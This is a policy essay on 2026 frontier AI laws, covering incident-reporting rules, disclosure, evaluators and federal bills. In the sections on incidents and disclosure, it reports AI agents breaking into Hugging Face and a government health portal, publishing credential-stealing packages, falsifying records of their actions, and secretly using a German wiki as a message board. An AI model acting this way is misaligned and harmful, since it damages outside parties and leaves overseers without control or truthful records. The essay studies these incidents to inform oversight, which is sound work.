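The American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of their requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what precautions they take, and how they protect unreleased parameters from theft. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

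Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, on or before the day of release. Some of the contents are trivial, such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

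The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes.

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely following California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting duties by regulation.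 This power could be useful if models become dangerous in ways legislators did not foresee.

Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the report to the state within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls work. It does not test the model's safety, so a developer that follows a weak framework could get a good report.

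The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, document the results for regulators and for companies that build on the models, and report serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press. It also reports that officials can order a model off the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

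| Law | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
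| EU AI Act | European AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover | Enforcement from August 2026 |

The code of practice makes the European deadline more precise. It allows five days for cybersecurity incidents and fifteen for serious harm, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

### What counts as an incident

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, but it is hard to say whether the law required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, explains why.

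Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications. They added the section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and it relies on the same definition. Read literally, the definition does not seem to cover the attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nobody was hurt, and nothing public points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining category is harm to property, which seems to mean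 physical property.

The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice has a similar rule. LawAI thinks these provisions cover attacks carried out by a model as well as attacks on one, since reporting is meant to tell officials about dangers they cannot see. That seems the better reading, but courts do not have to follow either document.

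It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that are not on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before anyone broke into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not disclosing the incident.

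Two other incidents suggest that the uncertainty matters. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported the break-in. Both incidents happened before the AI Office could enforce the rules. OpenAI may have believed that the law did not require a report, and without a clearer definition, it is hard to show that it was wrong.

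California's definition of a critical safety incident has different gaps. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the European definition as LawAI reads it, California's explicitly includes intangible property, so damage from a cyberattack could count, but very few attacks cost $1 billion.

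Only the remaining category might fit the break-in at Hugging Face. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. But the developer has to judge whether the risk is materially higher, and an honest company could decide either way. The law also exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York copied these categories almost word for word, so its tighter deadline will not help with an incident that falls outside them.

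LawAI recommends basing reporting on events that anyone can recognise instead of on such judgements. Developers would have to report any theft of an unreleased model's parameters, any model's escape from their controls and any cyberattack a model carries out on its own, whether or not it does damage. They would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could not avoid reporting them by not looking. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI.

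In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim also count as incidents events that could have caused harm but did not. These near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. They may also be very common. A LawAI article from September cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider a problem. A small state office could not read that many reports. A sensible law might require immediate reports of the most serious near misses and regular totals for the rest.

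### What the public has learned so far

The events of July show how little the laws contributed to public knowledge. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but The National (2026) could not find out whether OpenAI had told any American federal agency.

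In late August OpenAI published two technical reports on the attack (Kahn, 2026). No American law required that much detail. SB 53 requires only that a developer tell the state when an incident happened, why it counts as one, and whether the company was using the model internally, and give a "short and plain" account of events.

Voluntary disclosure worked less well in another case. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, but Insurance Business found that the Commission would not confirm when the report arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the European reporting duty informed officials before the incident was in the news.

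Other companies have had similar incidents. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May. Several developers have disclosed incidents, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many remain private. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI thinks voluntary reports are not enough and wants reporting to be mandatory.

California's law has had a limited effect on what companies publish about their safety plans. According to its text, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks. They were also already issuing reports with new models, known as system cards, which satisfy the law if they contain the required information. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its published promises or making false statements about them.

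An early dispute showed how outsiders can use these disclosures. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards that OpenAI had not used. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The group could make its case by comparing two published documents. But OpenAI had written the disputed rule itself, and a violation would have been harder to allege if the framework had been vaguer.

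Companies' record before SB 53 gives some reason to doubt that they would keep disclosing information without a law. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

| Edition | Average score | Highest score |
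|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 95 |

The averages are not strictly comparable across editions. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit information instead of searching for it themselves, and some companies disclosed things they had never published. The third edition used revised questions and included new companies. These changes account for part of the rise and fall. The range of scores is more informative, since in the third edition IBM scored 95 while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business, though IBM has less at stake in the race to build the most capable model.

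Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models on users. SB 53 does little to change this, although another California law requires developers to publish information about training data. Neither SB 53 nor the New York law requires companies to publish how often their chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the kind of figure Narayanan and Kapoor asked for in 2023. Both laws focus on catastrophes, so the public could learn more about a company's plans for preventing a biological attack than about mistakes that affect people every day.

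### What should stay secret

Some secrecy is reasonable. If a model escapes through an unknown flaw in common software, publishing the details before anyone fixes the flaw would help attackers exploit it. Describing how a developer guards its unreleased parameters, or wording that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, would also help attackers. California and New York let developers remove such information, along with trade secrets, from published documents. The developer must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

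California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records laws, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because the laws cover only a few large companies, these reports may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

A better rule would have the state promptly publish the date of an incident, the developer, the kind of failure and whether it affected anyone outside the company. These facts are of little use to an attacker. The state could add technical details once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack suggest that a company can explain a serious failure publicly within weeks.

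Other developers need the technical details of an incident sooner than the public does. If one laboratory's models have escaped through a flaw in software for fetching code packages, a competitor using the same software would want to know that day. California can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and appropriate state agencies, but LawAI points out that the state cannot send them to other developers at risk. LawAI recommends sending those developers confidential alerts. It also recommends letting California's emergency office demand records, question witnesses and examine the systems involved, because a brief report may not explain what went wrong.

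Private reports on internal use could be the most valuable, since they can cover models the public has not yet heard of. At present they may contain very little, because California requires a summary of "any assessment" without saying what the developer must assess. LawAI suggests that a useful report would compare the internal model with the best one on sale, describe what the internal model can reach on the company's network, and estimate how much AI research the model is doing. Much of this would be commercially sensitive, so companies are more likely to be frank if they trust the office to keep it private.

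Companies are also more likely to be frank if a report does not automatically lead to punishment. Under the European code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by shielding reporting companies from sanctions, as some aviation schemes do. That would reduce the incentive to hide failures, but it might also let a careless developer escape a penalty by reporting its failures. A government could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports, and withhold it from companies that were reckless or kept making the same mistake.

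## Who answers to whom under early rules?

A law can force a developer to reveal a bad decision without holding anyone accountable for it. Accountability requires that someone explain the decision, that someone else be able to judge it, and that consequences follow if the judgement is unfavourable. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a written record provides only "answerability" unless it can lead to a correction, a change in the organisation or a penalty.

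The largest American AI companies answer to the federal government mainly through promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

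Other instruments give the three powers to different people.

| Instrument | Who explains | Who judges | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The companies that signed | Evaluators and company boards | Only the company's own board |
| State disclosure law | The developer | State officials and the public | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's staff | The evaluators | Nobody outside the company |
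| Lawsuit by an injured person | The developer, in court | A judge or jury | The court |
| Licence | The developer | A regulator | The regulator, by refusing permission |
| Voluntary pause | The developer | The developer | The developer |

A lawsuit has all three parts, but only after somebody has suffered harm. Licensing puts them in place beforehand, but it gives one regulator two of them, so somebody else has to be able to judge the regulator.

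### Someone who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask who inside the company can actually stop a training run or a release, rather than just recommend a delay. A satisfactory answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that outsiders can check, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. OpenAI's ability to halt a job within 35 seconds provides a number, but it is still unclear whose order counts and who is accountable if nobody gives it.

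Warnings alone may achieve little. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, an executive who overrode a warning would have to record the reason beforehand, and the public summary would name that executive. Reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, regardless of its outcome. If they judged outcomes instead, executives might avoid justified risks, as a surgeon might turn away the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

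### Has regulation concentrated the industry?

In 2023 Andreessen, Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. A few companies do now control frontier AI, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google making the strongest closed models. But they reached that position before any government required a licence, and before officials could enforce the Californian and European rules.

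The cost of computing is a much better explanation. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found, the cost of competing rises about fourteenfold in three years. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it for future years. A start-up with enough money to compete on that scale could also afford to write a safety report.

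Economists could look for a separate effect of the rules by checking whether developers stay just below a legal threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. But so few developers are near the line that a cluster below it might be chance. Regulation also adds to the cost of computing, because American export controls make advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Those controls protect an American lead, but they are trade policy and would exist without any safety law.

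Howard expected insiders to keep full models while everyone else got only a chat window. In hacking, outsiders have so far had to wait about half a year for an open-weight model as good as the best closed ones. That is a much smaller gap than he feared, although running such a large model still takes expensive hardware. But the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that an American licence could not stop, so the small gap doesn't show that American licences would be harmless. A six-month lead could also become more valuable if the leading developers use unreleased models to build better ones.

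The critics' best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when American officials wrote a framework for examining AI models before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House then decided to show the framework only to selected companies. Smaller laboratories were unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

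Even a voluntary framework could favour the companies that helped to shape it, because a newcomer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. Officials said they were also talking to "many more" companies. They have good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, but publishing how long a review lasts and how to contest the result would not help hackers.

The 2023 prediction therefore anticipated the industry's direction, but its explanation has so far proved mostly wrong. Computing costs have been the main cause, and official favouritism is a newer risk.

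### Capture or conviction?

When Amodei outlined his plan for legislation in November 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture". Sacks already distrusted the alarm about AI. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives", Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also called the idea that humanity will soon go extinct a "hoax" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

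Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told worried companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Vice President JD Vance gave similar advice: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

It is fair to ask why a company keeps building something it calls dangerous. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, and a common rule is meant to solve that problem. In his November essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more good by staying at the front, where its safety practices put pressure on competitors to copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He may be sincere, but Anthropic's investors also want the company to stay at the front.

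Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, so it is more useful to look at what the company would give up. If it sincerely supports a rule, it should still do so when the rule burdens it more than its rivals, and when someone else chooses the examiners. It should also ask for the same rule in private as in public.

Anthropic's record on these tests is mixed. Its plan to make companies wait before using a much more capable model for research would restrict the leading company first, but might also make that company harder to overtake. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would require developers to hire independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would stop companies from picking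 the most lenient ones. Anthropic would be unlikely to propose evaluators it couldn't choose if it wanted only easy rules. The framework would also let the government block risky models.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately to lawmakers is evidence for the opposite view. Politico published the draft in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress. He thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Hashim favours strong regulation, and the discussion draft may contain concessions meant to win votes. Still, he bases his complaint on a document, while the suggestion that a resignation was staged is a guess about motives.

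Sacks and Hashim also fear different kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules burdensome enough to hold back its competitors. Hashim thinks it wants weak rules that it can easily meet, which would also make Congress less willing to pass stronger ones. A single law could be easy for Anthropic to meet and still hold back smaller competitors, because fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies. Legislators can reduce the harm to competitors by exempting small developers, and the risk of weak rules by writing the standards themselves.

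### Evaluators inside the companies

The main change in outside scrutiny during 2026 was physical access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

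OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations that study AI models as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on a developer's own account, since an evaluator working inside the company can notice problems that no law would require it to report. But the comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' power, because bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only question, warn and publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding when legislators later passed statutes.

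The power to redact matters most when a finding is embarrassing. A company can call almost anything about an unreleased model confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company be allowed to withhold the content of a passage from a published record if it discloses that it has done so, why, and for how long. This rule is useful, and evaluators could adopt it. An evaluator can refuse a company's request for delay, but may hesitate if it needs the company's goodwill to keep its access.

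Money creates a similar problem. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica recalls that before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many shaky securities got top grades. For AI, he would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Demand for auditors is about to rise, but few organisations can do this work, and METR already has people at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the same few auditors examine every developer, they may all miss the same problems.

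### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator still depends on employees who will explain what they know. At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed safety programmes.

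OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the specific violations.

The three researchers gave their accounts on social media and in a joint letter. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang wrote that the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's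 near-term interests. On 1 September, The Information had published concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and all three denied leaking them.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a real rule while doing valuable safety work. An employer that wants to remove a critic can also search for a rule the critic has broken. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here, because OpenAI controls the evidence and judged its own case.

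The letter expressed fears that the dismissals would help OpenAI justify ending or sharply limiting its work with METR, and that current employees would become afraid to speak. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor about six weeks later, so the work has continued. But a new contract with METR does little to make employees less afraid, because anyone deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator's question will remember that METR's last contact lost his job.

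California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. A legislature could extend this protection to reports made to approved evaluators and let an independent official examine the dismissal of anyone who has been working with one. Companies could help by writing down in advance what their staff may tell an evaluator, which would also protect the companies from genuine leaks.

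### When the government misuses its powers

Early in 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a supply chain risk. The designation comes from a 2018 defence law intended to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. If the designation held, contractors such as Amazon and Google could not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep factories supplying the Korean War.

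The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the dispute in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He thought the department could reasonably have refused to buy from Anthropic, since an army should not rely on a supplier that might cut it off. But he objected to officials trying to destroy the company's other business because it would not sell on their terms.

Patel concluded that supporters of AI regulation, including Anthropic, had been naive. He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are vague enough for a government to use against models it dislikes. Officials might call a model manipulative because it criticises the president's tariffs, or a security threat because it refuses to help with surveillance. He would ban specific destructive uses of AI and limit by law how the government can use it. He conceded that some regulation was inevitable and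 could help companies that would each take more care if their rivals did too.

His warning is a strong argument against broad discretion. But older statutes had already given the department the means to threaten Anthropic, so the dispute doesn't show that a country is safer without AI laws. A licensing law would give officials a more direct way to apply pressure, though a narrow law could also restrain them if it listed the only grounds for refusing a model, set a deadline and let a judge review the decision quickly.

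The American constitution already sets some limits on regulators. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favour approval rules, examine how courts might treat them under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon requiring an export licence. A district court agreed with him that software can be speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend that protection to object code, the machine instructions that people don't normally read. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the question remains open.

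Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to build a model as speech, but probably not its trained parameters. Even if courts did protect a model as speech, they might still allow an approval system that required officials to decide quickly and let a judge promptly review a refusal. Courts have accepted some licensing of speech under those conditions. An order keeping AI research secret would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

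Mark and Scher also think an agency would need a new act of Congress before it could require approval for AI models. That makes the informal American system of 2026 legally fragile. It also makes the system less accountable than licensing would be, because a company that gives in to pressure under a "voluntary" framework has no formal refusal to challenge in court.

The rules for developers would not limit how governments use AI, since a model can pass every safety test and still serve an abusive official. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, published by LawAI, observes that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because their values and interests differ from the president's. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would weaken that restraint. The article proposes giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, much as the Senate has over senior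 appointments.

### Who may block a model?

By December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What keeps it off the market |
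|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government decision to block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ most when officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could go ahead unless the government intervened, so a slow regulator might let a dangerous model out. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait, so a slow regulator would delay safe models as well. The FRONTIER Act also sets no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model could be harder to predict and defend.

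Under all three bills, the President would be among the people with the most influence over a decision, because the President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. A president could use that influence to punish a company, as Patel fears, or to protect a favoured one from a block. Congress could give the regulator's head a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has become less willing to protect officials from dismissal.

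A developer could normally ask a federal court to overturn a refusal to approve a model. The judge would check whether officials had stayed within the law and given adequate reasons, and would usually leave the technical judgement to them. An approval would be much harder to contest, because someone who fears that an approved model is dangerous generally cannot sue until it has caused, or is about to cause, a concrete injury. Appeals would therefore tend to make release more likely. An independent panel with power to reopen approvals would make the system more balanced but would add delay.

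The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability would help address a complaint from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who told a conference in September that it was "too easy" to blame an agent and conclude that nobody was responsible. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent rate of growth, the computation used to train frontier models would increase about elevenfold in that time.

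The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. But White reports that in September the Republican senator Ted Cruz was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that might require companies to get approval before launching certain models.

### Washington or the states?

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters in Congress have asked for less over time. A 2025 Senate draft would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed it because AI was advancing too fast for a ban that long. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed three years of pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan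 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single standard. If one state ordered changes to a model and another forbade them, a developer could not sell the same product in both. A strict rule in California can also affect people in Texas who had no vote on it, because developers rarely make a separate model for each state. So far the conflict is small, since New York copied much of California's law.

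State laws also provide a second enforcer. If a federal regulator became too close to the companies, or stopped enforcing its rules after an election, a state attorney general could still bring a case. Anthropic has publicly argued that Congress should override state laws only on the specific safety matters a federal law covers, and only if that law is at least as strict. The condition is sensible, but a strict law may still be weakly enforced. Congress could let state officials enforce the federal standard too, which would keep the second enforcer while giving developers one set of rules.

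Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter, expects federal law to then set minimum requirements that states can add to. President Trump could still veto such a law.

### What voters want

According to Hashim and colleagues, a poll for the AI policy publication Transformer found that American voters want their next president to back a slowdown in AI. That is some evidence that support for restraint extends beyond nervous experts and self-interested companies. But the poll doesn't settle who should have the power to slow AI down. A voter could want slower progress and still distrust a Commerce Secretary with the power to block models, or she could stop supporting a slowdown if it delayed a medical treatment she needed.

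Politicians in both parties have noticed the public mood but drawn different conclusions from it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argues that his party should offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the revised FRONTIER Act, argues that Democrats can't wait for the 2028 election to pass the protections voters are asking for.
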